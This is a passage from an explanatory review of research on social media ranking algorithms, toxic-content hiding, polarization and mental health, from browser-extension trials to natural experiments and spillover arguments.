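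The competition winners added new posts to feeds. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced the most political fifth of the feed, partly with posts that defied expectations, such as news that Texas was producing more solar power than California. "Diverse Approval" replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. "Add News" inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings, and these stories made up as much as 15 percent of the feed.

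| Algorithm | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | 0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | 0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | 0.06 | −0.51* | 0.01 |
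| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | 0.19 | −0.04 |

An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

Across all five algorithms, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, with an interval of about −0.05 to just below zero. That is close to the estimated effect of leaving Facebook for five weeks in 2020, even though the extension recorded an average of only about 8.5 minutes of use a day across the three sites. A well-aimed change to a feed may reduce polarization as much as removing the feed, perhaps because leaving a platform also removes posts that make people warmer towards opponents. Both estimates are too uncertain to support a confident conclusion.

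In the Challenge, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points in the X trial, but the X figure measured only warmth towards the other party. About half of the 1.5-point change came from people cooling towards their own party, so they probably warmed to the other party by less than one point. The 1.5-point change is also not statistically significant by itself (p is about 0.06).

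### How firm is the result on polarization?

Only 9,386 of the 16,823 people who installed the extension and answered the first survey kept it for a week. That loss makes the sample less typical but can't have biased the comparison between groups, because nobody's feed changed during the first two weeks. The later losses matter more. Only 53 percent of the remaining people answered at least one of the two later surveys, so the polarization result is based on about 5,000 people, and 3,739 answered the last survey.

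People with changed feeds answered at almost the same rate as the control group (a difference of 0.3 percentage points). This is reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have dropped out of each group. If Add News drove away people who dislike the other party, while the control group lost people at random, polarization would seem to fall even if nobody changed their mind about politics. The team reduced this risk by comparing people's later answers with their own earlier ones.

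The team preregistered its plan to pool the five algorithms, so it didn't choose to pool them after seeing a weak result. Pooling gives the study more power, and all five estimates are in the same direction. But the pooled figure is only the average effect on polarization of changes designed by informed researchers, so it can't show which change works. Adding the penalty for toxicity seemed to help, but the difference between the two bridging algorithms could easily be chance.

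The study also had ten primary outcomes, and a simple correction for ten tests would raise the pooled effect's p-value from about 0.02 to roughly 0.2. A real effect is more plausible than that corrected figure suggests, because the X trial, run by a different team with a different method, found a change in the same direction. X may account for much of the effect in the Challenge. Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimate falls to 0.015 SD and is no longer significant. It stays at 0.027 SD if the analysis excludes only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, so heavy X users weren't responsible for the effect.

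In *Another algorithm is possible*, a commentary on the Challenge, Tom Stafford argues that the platforms' usual algorithms tend to polarize people and that most alternatives would be an improvement. He bases this on all five estimates being negative. The Challenge doesn't quite support his conclusion, because four of the five algorithms were designed to reduce polarization and could do so even if the usual ranking had no effect on it.

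People with the new algorithms reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD). The index covered meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. Two of the algorithms, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, accounted for most of the difference. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that news about the other side may simply be "a downer". He adds that the team had no real chance to test the algorithms on users first.

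General wellbeing did not change, and the data rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.03 SD. News knowledge did not rise either, even with Add News, but each survey tested it with only five headlines and could have missed a modest gain.

### Hiding toxic posts

Two other experiments removed rude content, regardless of its politics. Both used classifiers that estimate what share of people would call a text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough that someone might leave the conversation. The extension hid anything that scored above about one third.

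In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people and used a browser extension to hide toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them for six weeks. The extension removed about 7 percent of the posts, comments and replies that this group would otherwise have seen.

People used the platforms a little less. An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 percent. They saw 27 percent fewer ads on Facebook and 6 percent fewer on Twitter. But they spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other sites, mostly other social media such as Reddit, so they didn't spend less time online overall.

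Their own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30 percent on Facebook and 25 percent on Twitter, which is direct evidence that toxicity spreads from one user to another. People may copy the tone of what they read, or they may just have had fewer insults to answer.

The control group in this experiment lost no posts, so having less to read might explain some of the drop in use. To test toxicity separately, the team showed posts to 4,120 people in an online survey and varied how many of the posts were toxic. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, even though they earned nothing for clicking. There was also some evidence that people wanted more money to read more posts like the hateful one, but not to read posts with swearing. This fits the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people can find a post hard to resist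 without benefiting from seeing it.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) tested an extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. Participants answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression before the trial and six weeks into it. Among the 664 people analyzed, symptoms were 0.15 SD worse in the group with hidden posts (interval 0.05 to 0.25), or 0.7 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and 0.9 points on the 24-point depression scale. This is the opposite of what one would expect if toxic posts attract clicks that people would rather not make.

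The team split the control group to test whether losing any posts at random would have the same effect. Half kept their normal feeds, while the extension hid posts and comments from the other half at random, at a rate meant to be similar to that in the toxicity groups. Random hiding did not make symptoms worse. Toxicity hiding worsened symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with random hiding (p = 0.002), so the type of post seems to matter. However, people with random hiding had slightly fewer symptoms than people with normal feeds (0.08 SD, well within the range of chance). The published figures therefore imply that toxicity hiding had a smaller effect, about 0.12 SD, compared with normal feeds alone.

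Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think people lost a sense of company. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, and symptoms worsened more among people whose feeds had a larger share of posts from ordinary users rather than public figures and organizations. The effect was near zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. People may find a friend's angry post unpleasant but still learn from it what the friend cares about.

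The evidence on loneliness is weaker than the headline estimate of 0.34 SD suggests. That estimate comes from about 170 people, and the team added the loneliness questions only after early results had shown symptoms getting worse. Participants in the first wave answered these questions only at twelve weeks, when the estimated effect was 0.07 SD and not significant. Combining the waves gives an estimate of 0.21 SD.

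The effect on symptoms has better support. It was similar in both waves, one before the 2024 election and one in summer 2025, and people were equally likely to finish the study whether or not the extension was hiding toxic posts. But the team aimed to recruit about 2,600 people and enrolled only 1,394, half of whom completed the six-week survey. In a trial this size, an estimate has to reach about 0.10 SD to be significant, so the true effect could well be smaller than 0.15 SD.

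It's also surprising that hiding about 8 percent of posts on a computer would harm people more than twice as much as leaving Facebook in 2020 helped them. The Challenge's "Downrank Toxic" algorithm provides a partial check. Tested on 1,400 people, it had no detectable effect on wellbeing, and the interval excludes a worsening of more than about 0.05 SD. Both results could be right, because moving toxic posts down is milder than hiding them and the wellbeing questionnaire measured different things from the symptom scales. Still, the finding that hiding toxicity harms mental health needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

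Even if the result holds up, it covers only the people reading the posts and leaves out the benefits to the targets of abuse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest putting a warning on toxic posts that lets people view them anyway, and moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures. They do not recommend that platforms stop moderating.

### Different content affects different outcomes

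Most of the toxic posts that partisans saw in the mental health trial were not political. The political share was about 9 percent on Facebook, and on X it was 25 percent for Democrats and 34 percent for Republicans. A filter for rude language therefore mostly removes posts that don't attack a political party, and there is no reason to expect it to change people's feelings about parties very much.

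Hiding toxic posts removes more political posts that favor the user's own side than posts that favor the other. On X, 44 percent of the toxic political posts that partisans encountered favored their own party, 15 percent favored the other, and the rest were unclear. Hiding them removes some hostility, but also signs that other people share the user's views. This might explain why symptoms worsened among Democrats and Republicans but hardly changed among independents.

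For polarization, what a post expresses seems to matter more than who wrote it. Meta's 2020 experiment on like-minded sources selected posts by source, so it treated a friend's pet photos the same as a friend's political insults, and it found no measurable effect. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts by content and found an effect within a week. The platforms and elections differed, so the comparison isn't decisive, but it helps explain how an experiment could change a large part of the feed without targeting the posts that affect attitudes.

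None of the four projects found a way of ranking posts that produced a lasting improvement in mood. Showing people less partisan hostility reduced anger and sadness only in the moment, and the Challenge's algorithms did not improve wellbeing. If engagement ranking harms wellbeing mainly by encouraging overuse or social comparison, changing the tone of the posts people see would not address the main cause.

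### Does less harmful ranking cost engagement?

The title of the Challenge's paper describes less polarization "without sacrificing engagement", which is roughly true of total use but not of every platform. In the team's main estimates, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 percent) and 0.20 on Reddit (11 percent), and rose by 0.32 on X (11 percent).

Those figures seem to describe only two of the five algorithms. They are almost identical to the separate estimates for the two bridging algorithms combined, perhaps because the analysis matched people by start date and the other three algorithms started later. A simple average of all five gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and 0.13 on X. The margins of error may also be too narrow, because the team calculated them with a method for long series of daily data instead of grouping each person's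 days together, as is usual when people are randomly assigned individually.

Nobody knows why X differed. Stafford speculates that X, unlike Facebook and Reddit, had made its feed so infuriating that people welcomed a calmer one. That would fit Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter users disliked the political tweets its algorithm chose for them. But Diverse Approval also offered a calmer feed, and it cut time on X by half a minute a day. Some people may have moved between sites, since time on Facebook hardly changed among those who didn't use X.

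The X trial found no significant change in visits, reposts or likes, but it was too small to rule one out. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.52 percent in the control group, but the difference wasn't significant. Hostile posts did not attract more engagement than other political posts, although political posts attracted more than non-political ones. If this holds more widely, a platform could rank the most hostile political posts lower without losing much engagement, as long as it kept the other political posts.

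Hiding toxic content has the clearest drawback for platforms. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that a platform that does so on its own loses users' time and ad views, partly to competitors, while some of the benefit goes to other people and sites. A company may therefore have good reason not to hide toxic content even when doing so would be worthwhile for society. This is an argument for applying the same rule to every platform.

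The most promising compromise in these trials is the algorithm that promoted constructive posts and moved toxic ones down. It reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening the experience people reported. Total time on the three sites changed by −0.06 minutes a day, with an interval equivalent to about −4 to +3 percent. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a 4 percent loss, which would matter to a large platform, but it is evidence against the idea that a less divisive feed must drive people away. Members of the Challenge team are now building tools for similar feeds on Bluesky, where researchers can see whether people choose them without being paid.

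## Evidence from whole communities

The browser-extension trials and the deactivation experiments changed social media only for scattered individuals. To learn what happens when a platform arrives in a whole community, or changes for all its users, economists mostly rely on natural experiments. They look for a platform that reached some places earlier than others, or that suddenly changed while its rivals didn't, and compare the two groups before and after the arrival or change.

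The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose a new platform reaches college A but not college B. The share of students reporting depression rises from 20 to 24 percent at A, and from 15 to 17 percent at B. The estimated effect is (24 − 20) − (17 − 15), or 2 percentage points. A's higher starting rate doesn't affect the estimate, because the method compares changes.

The comparison assumes that A would also have risen by 2 points without the platform. This assumption, called parallel trends, is impossible to verify because nobody can observe A without the platform in the same year. Researchers can check whether the two colleges followed similar trends in earlier years. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but something else could still have happened at A when the platform arrived.

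### Facebook's spread across US colleges

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin applied this method to Facebook's early years. Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to the general public in September 2006. Between those dates, it admitted colleges group by group and required new users to have a college email address. By September 2005, about 85 percent of students at colleges with access had a profile.

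The team worked out when Facebook reached each of 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page. They matched these dates to a national survey of student health with more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008. Their index of poor mental health covered symptoms such as hopelessness and anxiety, as well as depression diagnoses and treatment.

Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 SD, and the published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 percent, and to about 22 percent of the effect of losing a job. The estimate averages over all students, including those who never joined.

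The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective, and their students already had worse mental health. But the trends at earlier and later colleges showed no sign of diverging before Facebook arrived. The estimate also hardly changed (0.077 SD) when the team allowed for a separate steady trend in each group of colleges.

A second comparison, between students at the same college who took the survey at the same time, doesn't assume parallel trends between colleges. Students who had had access to Facebook for longer had worse mental health. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard senior had had access for more than three full semesters, and a first-year for only one. Another cause could have affected older students more in just those years, but its timing would have to match Facebook's launch dates at many colleges.

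The overall effect of Facebook's arrival is about the same size as the 0.09 SD gain in wellbeing from leaving Facebook in the 2018 deactivation trial. For depression alone, the estimates are 0.07 SD for Facebook's arrival and 0.09 SD for leaving it. Braghieri and colleagues say this similarity is consistent with the harm coming mainly from students' own use rather than from spillovers, although the two studies differ in period, participants and method. The similarity is also some evidence against community effects being many times larger than individual ones. Harm to students without accounts can't explain much of the result. They made up about 15 percent of students, so if they alone had been harmed, their mental health would have had to worsen by an implausible 0.57 SD.

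Even an effect of this size could matter for national trends. Facebook's arrival raised the share of students who had been severely depressed in the past year by 3 percentage points, and that share grew by about 12 points between 2000 and 2019. The team concludes that Facebook could account for roughly 24 percent of the increase. But the estimate assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for 15 years and didn't build up with use. The comparison between seniors and first-years suggests that it did.

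### Comparison with other students

According to Braghieri and colleagues, the most likely explanation is that Facebook led students to compare themselves unfavorably with others. The effect was significantly larger for students with credit card debt and for those who lived off campus, who probably missed more of the social life they saw online.

After Facebook arrived, students also gave higher estimates of how much alcohol their peers drank, while their reports of their own drinking changed much less. Their estimates of typical drinking became no more accurate, and on one question they got worse. Beliefs about drug use didn't change, which makes sense because students often posted about drinking but rarely about drugs. Many students seem to have mistaken a selective picture of campus life for a typical one.

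This is good evidence that Facebook distorted beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs made anyone depressed. The team acknowledges that students who lived off campus could have suffered more for other reasons. The main rival explanation, that Facebook distracted people, has less support. The share of students who said the internet or computer games were a problem for them rose by only about 5 percent, which was not statistically significant.

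This study measures the effect of access to a social network, and none of the harm it found came from engagement optimization as it works today. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, points out that the site in the study had profiles and friends but no feed of content. Facebook added a personalized, ranked feed later. Braghieri and colleagues suspect that ranking has made comparison worse, because people now see more relevant news about their friends without looking for it, but their data can't test this. If access was enough to harm students in 2005, switching off the ranking algorithm today might leave much of the harm in place.

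Studies of high-speed internet cover later years and younger people, but their evidence is less direct. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the US in which mental health worsened as broadband spread, especially among young women and girls. They also found one study with the opposite result, in which broadband expansion in the US from 2000 to 2008 was associated with fewer suicides. The researchers attribute the decrease mainly to stronger local economies. Most of that period came before social media was widespread, so the study doesn't contradict the others. But it shows that broadband can affect mental health through jobs and income, which makes it hard to attribute the later declines to social media alone.

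### Instagram's switch to a ranked feed

In 2016 Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) used the change to study the ranking algorithm itself. Using a Dutch panel survey of the same people over time, it compared people with an Instagram account to people with accounts only on other platforms, before and after the switch.

The mental health of teenagers on Instagram got worse relative to the comparison group. Mandile argues that greater openness about mental health problems doesn't explain the result, and that the algorithm probably did harm by favoring posts that invite negative comparisons.

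Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing engagement optimization on a whole community, because everyone's friends got the ranked feed too. But the comparison is weaker than the one between colleges. Teenagers choose whether to join Instagram, and those who do may differ from those who don't in ways that change over time. For example, if more girls than boys used Instagram, and girls' mental health was already declining faster, the gap between users and non-users would have widened even without a change to the feed. Following the same people removes fixed differences between them, but not differences that change over time.

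Instagram switched to a ranked feed only once, so anything else that happened to it in 2016 could be responsible for the result, including the August launch of Stories, its format for posts that disappear after a day. The estimate could instead be too small, because Twitter also introduced ranking in 2016 and part of the comparison group may therefore have had a similar change.

The 2023 experiment on X found no measurable effect on wellbeing when adults switched to the ranked feed. Random assignment makes it more reliable on that question, but it tested them one at a time on a text-based platform, so its result and Mandile's could both be right. Mandile's finding needs replication, ideally in a country where researchers can follow many more teenagers.

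In a later policy article, *Social Media and Mental Health*, Makarin and Mandile (2025) write that causal research "consistently shows" harm. That is too strong, because several trials of cutting back on social media found no benefit. They also urge regulators to be cautious because people value social media highly, and addiction explains only part of that value.

### What students would give up for everyone to leave

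Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed US college students in summer 2023 to separate the value of an app from the fear of being the only one without it. The main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The researchers asked each user three questions about deactivating an account for four weeks.

The first was how much money the student would need to leave while everyone else stayed, measured with random offers as in the 2018 Facebook trial. For the second, the researchers said they would run a mass deactivation if they could recruit two thirds of the students at the university. They then asked how much the student would need to leave if all the other participants had also been asked to leave in return for payment.

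For the third question, each student decided for all participants, in case the researchers picked them to make the real decision. Students first chose whether everyone, themselves included, would leave or stay. If they chose leaving, the researchers offered them money to let everyone stay. A student who turned down $40, for example, valued everyone leaving at $40 or more. Students who chose staying named the payment they would need to let everyone leave.

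The averages below come from the June 2024 manuscript.

| Question | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Money they would give up for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone left | 60% | 46% |

Brookings (2026) describes these students as using platforms "they also wish didn't exist at all". Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. People who didn't use TikTok would have paid even more, $65 on average, for the users to leave.

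When the team put the same questions to users of navigation apps such as Google Maps, the average user needed a large payment to accept everyone losing the apps. Hostility to apps or leading wording therefore can't alone explain the students' answers.

The second row of the table suggests that the trap would be hard to escape. When the other participants were asked to leave, the average TikTok user still wanted $39 to do the same. If everyone agreed to quit, many would therefore be tempted to return, perhaps because they would enjoy being among the few with access. A rule that applied to everyone could last where a voluntary pact might not. The students' price fell below zero only when they decided for the whole group, not, as Haidt and Rausch write, once most others on campus also gave up the apps.

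The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Fewer than half of Instagram users wanted everyone to leave, and the median user valued keeping the app for everyone at $10. The sample also probably overstates discontent, because only 46 percent of Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation, and 57 percent of those said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39 percent of those who refused.

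The biggest limitation is that no mass deactivation took place, because the team didn't recruit two thirds of the students at any university. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions came close to deceiving people. Students thought the Instagram version had about a 45 percent chance of going ahead, so they had some reason to answer carefully. But they were predicting how a month without the app would feel, and nobody found out whether they were right. They were also valuing the whole platform, so their answers don't show how much of the problem comes from ranking.

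### Testing schools and countries

A better test would randomly select which schools or other groups get a social media restriction. Felton recommends this design, called a cluster-randomized trial, so that friends give up the apps together. This should reduce the fear of missing out that comes with leaving alone.

Such trials need many schools because pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 pupils from different schools. Suppose that 2 percent of the variation in wellbeing is between schools. A trial with 200 pupils per school then needs about five times as many pupils as a trial that assigns pupils individually (1 + 199 × 0.02 = 4.98). With 20 schools and 4,000 pupils, the margin of error would be about 0.14 SD. Researchers would need roughly 110 schools to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.085 SD, as in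 the college study. They could use fewer schools if they adjusted for pupils' answers at the start of the trial.

National age limits affect far more people. Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025, and World Happiness Report's *happiness and social media* (2026) lists Denmark, France and Spain among the countries planning similar rules. But a law that starts throughout a country on one day leaves no unaffected region to compare with. Researchers could compare Australians just under 16 with those just over, but many have friends in the other group, so the older group would feel some of the effects too. They could also compare Australia with other countries, which again requires parallel trends. If several countries introduce limits in different years, the comparison becomes more like the one between colleges, with less risk that a single local event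 explains the result.

Any such evaluation would measure the law's effect in practice, including on teenagers who keep their accounts by lying about their age. It would also be another test of access to the platforms. A rule that let teenagers stay on the platforms but banned ranked feeds for them would test engagement optimization more directly.

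## Why experiments on individuals can understate the harm

The large trials of leaving a platform or changing its feed mostly found average effects of about 0.1 SD or less. Skeptics cite such results against the claim that social media has done a lot to worsen teenagers' mental health. Felton argues that the trials don't test that claim. The claim is about teenagers who started using social media and kept using it for years, along with nearly everyone they knew. A typical trial measures what happens when one existing user, usually an adult, stops for a few weeks while their friends keep using it.

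Felton answers this one objection to the claim without endorsing the claim, and thinks economic troubles have plausibly harmed teenagers too. People can use arguments of this kind to excuse any null result, so each reason for thinking the trials miss something needs its own evidence, and some possible result should count against it.

### Quitting after years of use

Felton imagines two three-week trials, one in which teenagers who have never used social media start using it, and another in which teenagers who have used it daily for two years stop. If a teenager in the second trial has a habit of comparing herself with classmates and influencers, three weeks away may do little to break it. A teenager in the first trial may pick up the same habit within three weeks. If so, three weeks of use would do more harm than three weeks away would undo.

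Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use the term hysteresis for cases where removing a cause doesn't return things to how they were. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would stay almost as fluent, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

The best-measured example of this asymmetry is the experiment on X, where switching the ranking algorithm on shifted some opinions but switching it off didn't. For wellbeing, the asymmetry is still hypothetical, and the existing evidence leans slightly against it, since Facebook's arrival at colleges did about as much harm as leaving Facebook later undid. Researchers could test it directly by persuading a random half of a group of people who have never used a platform to wait a year before joining, and later having some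 of those who joined right away quit. If quitting reversed most of the harm, the asymmetry would no longer be a reason to distrust the trials.

### Weeks and years

Three years without social media might help a person much more than three weeks would. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short trials to a two-week study of people giving up cigarettes, which would find irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits. Felton notes that the benefit of leaving social media could instead fade as the novelty wears off.

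How much a short trial misses depends on how long the effects last. Suppose a feed makes its users 0.003 SD colder towards the other party each month. If that change never fades, ten years of use adds up to 0.36 SD (120 × 0.003). If a tenth of the accumulated change fades every month, the total levels off at 0.03 SD, where the monthly gain equals the monthly loss (0.003 ÷ 0.1). The table shows what a trial would find if it took people off the feed after those ten years.

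| | Total effect of ten years' use | Found after three months off | Found after three years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fades | 0.36 SD | 0.009 SD | 0.108 SD |
| A tenth fades each month | 0.03 SD | 0.008 SD | 0.029 SD |

A three-year trial could distinguish a serious harm from a trivial one, but the published trials of mood and attitudes last months at most, and even a perfectly precise three-month trial could barely do so. The 2018 Facebook survey found no difference in wellbeing after six months, which is some evidence against a harm that builds up quickly.

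Party loyalty is the clearest example of an outcome that changes slowly. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the 2020 Meta studies, says in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that political attitudes are "very sticky". Bak-Coleman and colleagues apply this to the 2020 deactivation trial, arguing that a few weeks off Facebook couldn't erase whatever it had already contributed to voters' opinions of Donald Trump. But if leaving a platform hardly changes people's attitudes, joining it may have hardly changed them either.

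The 2020 feed experiments found effects on affective polarization below 0.03 SD, while polarization in the US grew by 1.1 SD over 40 years. In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at Facebook and Twitter, tried to estimate how much of social media's effect these experiments missed. He made rough allowances for the size, length and timing of the feed changes, among other things, and guessed that the total effect is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure, or at most 0.3 to 0.6 SD. He also writes that the results are consistent with social media having caused all of the growth, but that would require a multiplier of about 37 (1.1 ÷ 0.03), and he doubts that social media is the main cause of the growth.

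Researchers can partly avoid the problem by measuring outcomes that change faster. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election* describes a study in which a month off Facebook changed the experiences people reported but not their attitudes towards others. The article recommends asking about specific experiences with content, whose effects may build up over time. If a feed change didn't alter even those experiences, there would be little reason to expect it to change attitudes later.

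### One person leaving and everyone leaving

Felton's main point is about scale, and it is easiest to see in the notation of potential outcomes, which are the results a person would have under each possible set of choices. Let Y_i(a, b) be the wellbeing of person i. The first entry, a, is 1 if that person leaves social media and 0 if they stay. The second entry, b, lists the same choices for everyone else, so "all 0" means that everyone else stays and "all 1" means that everyone else leaves. With n people in the community, and Σ meaning the sum over all of them:

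individual effect = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(1, all 0) − Y_i(0, all 0)]

community effect = (1/n) Σ [Y_i(1, all 1) − Y_i(0, all 0)]

Both formulas use as their baseline a world in which everyone uses social media. The individual effect is the average gain from leaving alone, and the community effect is the average gain when everyone leaves. The community effect minus the individual effect is the average of Y_i(1, all 1) − Y_i(1, all 0), which is how much someone who has already left gains when everyone else leaves too.

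In a hypothetical school, wellbeing has a standard deviation of 20 points and every student reacts the same way. A student's own social media use lowers her wellbeing by 2 points. Her schoolmates' use lowers it by another 4, because she hears about their online lives and they have less time for her. If she is the only one to quit, she also loses 1 point from missing their plans.

| Student's wellbeing | Everyone else uses social media | Nobody else does |
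|---|---|---|
| She uses it | 64 | 68 |
| She doesn't | 65 | 70 |

The individual effect is 65 − 64 = 1 point, or 0.05 SD. The community effect is 70 − 64 = 6 points, or 0.30 SD. A trial that recruits one student from each of many such schools measures only the left-hand column, so even a flawless trial could find just a sixth of the community effect.

The community effect isn't necessarily larger than the individual effect. If schoolmates' use mostly helped the student, for instance by keeping her informed about things she would otherwise miss, the bottom right number could be below 65. The individual effect is also the relevant one for someone deciding whether to quit alone.

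### Four kinds of spillover

Felton lists several ways in which other people's use could keep harming someone who has left.

One reason experiments on individuals can understate the harm is that people who leave a platform may still see its content. If Alice leaves, her friends may show her posts on their phones, so she goes on comparing herself with the people in them. Felton gives no measurement of how often this happens. Researchers could ask people who leave how many posts they still see this way. If they see hardly any, or if those who see many gain just as much from leaving, this spillover doesn't matter.

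Moods can also spread. If social media makes Alice's friends anxious, their anxiety may affect her even when she never sees a post. Felton cites research on emotional contagion, including a 2014 experiment on Facebook, but the argument doesn't depend on an estimate of how much of the harm spreads this way. A simple calculation suggests the spread would have to be strong for the total effect to be large. Suppose leaving directly improves mood by 0.06 SD, and each person's mood also moves by a fraction c of the average change among their friends. If everyone leaves, the total gain is 0.06 × (1 + c + c² + ...), or 0.06 ÷ (1 − c). With c = 0.3, the total is 0.086 SD. Reaching 0.30 SD would take c = 0.8, or four fifths of the average change among friends. Researchers could test whether moods spread by surveying the friends of people who deactivate in a trial. If they do, the friends' moods should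 improve too.

The exclusion of people who leave has better support because students in the collective-trap study put a monetary value on it, though they were predicting how they would feel. If groups that left together felt just as left out as people who left alone, exclusion would not explain a gap between individual and community effects.

Finally, institutions adapt to social media. If negative stories get more shares, news outlets may publish more of them, and Alice will read them whether or not she has an account. Felton points out that adaptation can also help, for example when public pressure makes platforms remove harmful content. No trial has measured this adaptation, and even one that randomized whole schools would miss it. A better test would compare news coverage before and after a platform stops carrying news in one country. If the stories stayed just as negative, Felton's example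 of news outlets would be much weaker.

### Have researchers measured the difference?

Spillovers on a social network can be larger than direct effects, as they were in a nationwide US voting experiment that Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite. Facebook showed people a message that let them share that they had voted and told them how many others had done so. It produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes among people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends, so the total was more than five times the direct effect. But the message worked by making voting visible to friends, and there is no reason to expect the same multiplier for depression.

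Platforms also account for spillovers in their own product tests. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) explains that on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, users who have a new feature influence users who don't by sharing videos with them. This makes the two groups more alike and shrinks the measured effect. The remedy is to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that companies have long used such designs, while the 2020 election experiments that Meta ran with academics randomized individuals.

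The most direct evidence on wellbeing comes from a trial in Indonesia, reported in SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026). SMRC, a polling firm, ran the trial with Princeton University in late 2025 and early 2026. They recruited 1,502 adults in 30 provincial capitals by visiting randomly chosen homes. One group of 399 people blocked social media on their phones for a month. A second group of 701 did so along with any willing adults in their household. The remaining 402 carried on as usual.

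Compared with the control group, wellbeing improved by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale among people who left on their own and by 1.6 points among those whose households could join in. Leaving alone significantly improved only sleep, while leaving with the household also significantly improved anxiety and the overall index.

Felton's argument predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak. About 10 percent of participants started with a score of 50 or less and the average was 71.2, which implies an SD of roughly 17 points if scores follow a bell curve. The two gains are then about 0.05 and 0.10 SD. A simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.13 SD, far more than the difference between the gains, and the slides include no direct test of that difference. Symptoms of depression showed the opposite pattern, falling more among people who left alone (2.1 points) than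 among those in the household group (1.4 points).

Something other than spillovers could also explain the result. Relatives who joined in each received 400,000 to 600,000 rupiah (very roughly $25 to $35), so the household group had more money coming in. They may also have made sure that the participant stuck to the rules. But Felton reports that only about 33 percent of the other household members complied, so the trial tested a weak version of leaving together. In the invented school, a student who left along with a third of the other students would gain 2.7 points instead of 6.

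A large trial would seriously weaken the argument from scale if it found that whole friend groups who left social media together gained no more than people who left alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to a University of Cambridge trial, now under way, that changes teenagers' social media use in groups. In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) agree that results could differ "if everyone quit together". They also say the 2020 deactivation study's co-authors disagree about how far its findings extend to other settings.

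### Creators don't respond to small trials

People who post for a living tailor their posts to the ranking most users have. Suppose an angry video gets 100,000 views under the usual ranking and would get 60,000 under a calmer one. If a trial gives the calmer ranking to 1 percent of users, the creator loses about 400 views and has no reason to change anything. If everyone gets the calmer ranking, the creator loses 40,000 views and may start making different videos. Trials on individuals therefore miss this change in what creators make.

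*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives two reasons why ordinary platform tests miss creators' responses to an algorithm. Researchers can't easily assign creators to separate groups, and creators take time to adapt. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models one such response, in which an algorithm can push creators to improve their work by not showing viewers anything below a certain quality.

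Some evidence suggests that creators respond to how feeds rank posts. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which creators who believed that ranking favors provocative posts adjusted what they made, and some thought that even toxic comments might help them. But these studies don't show how much calmer a feed would become if the ranking changed for everyone, or whether its readers would feel better.

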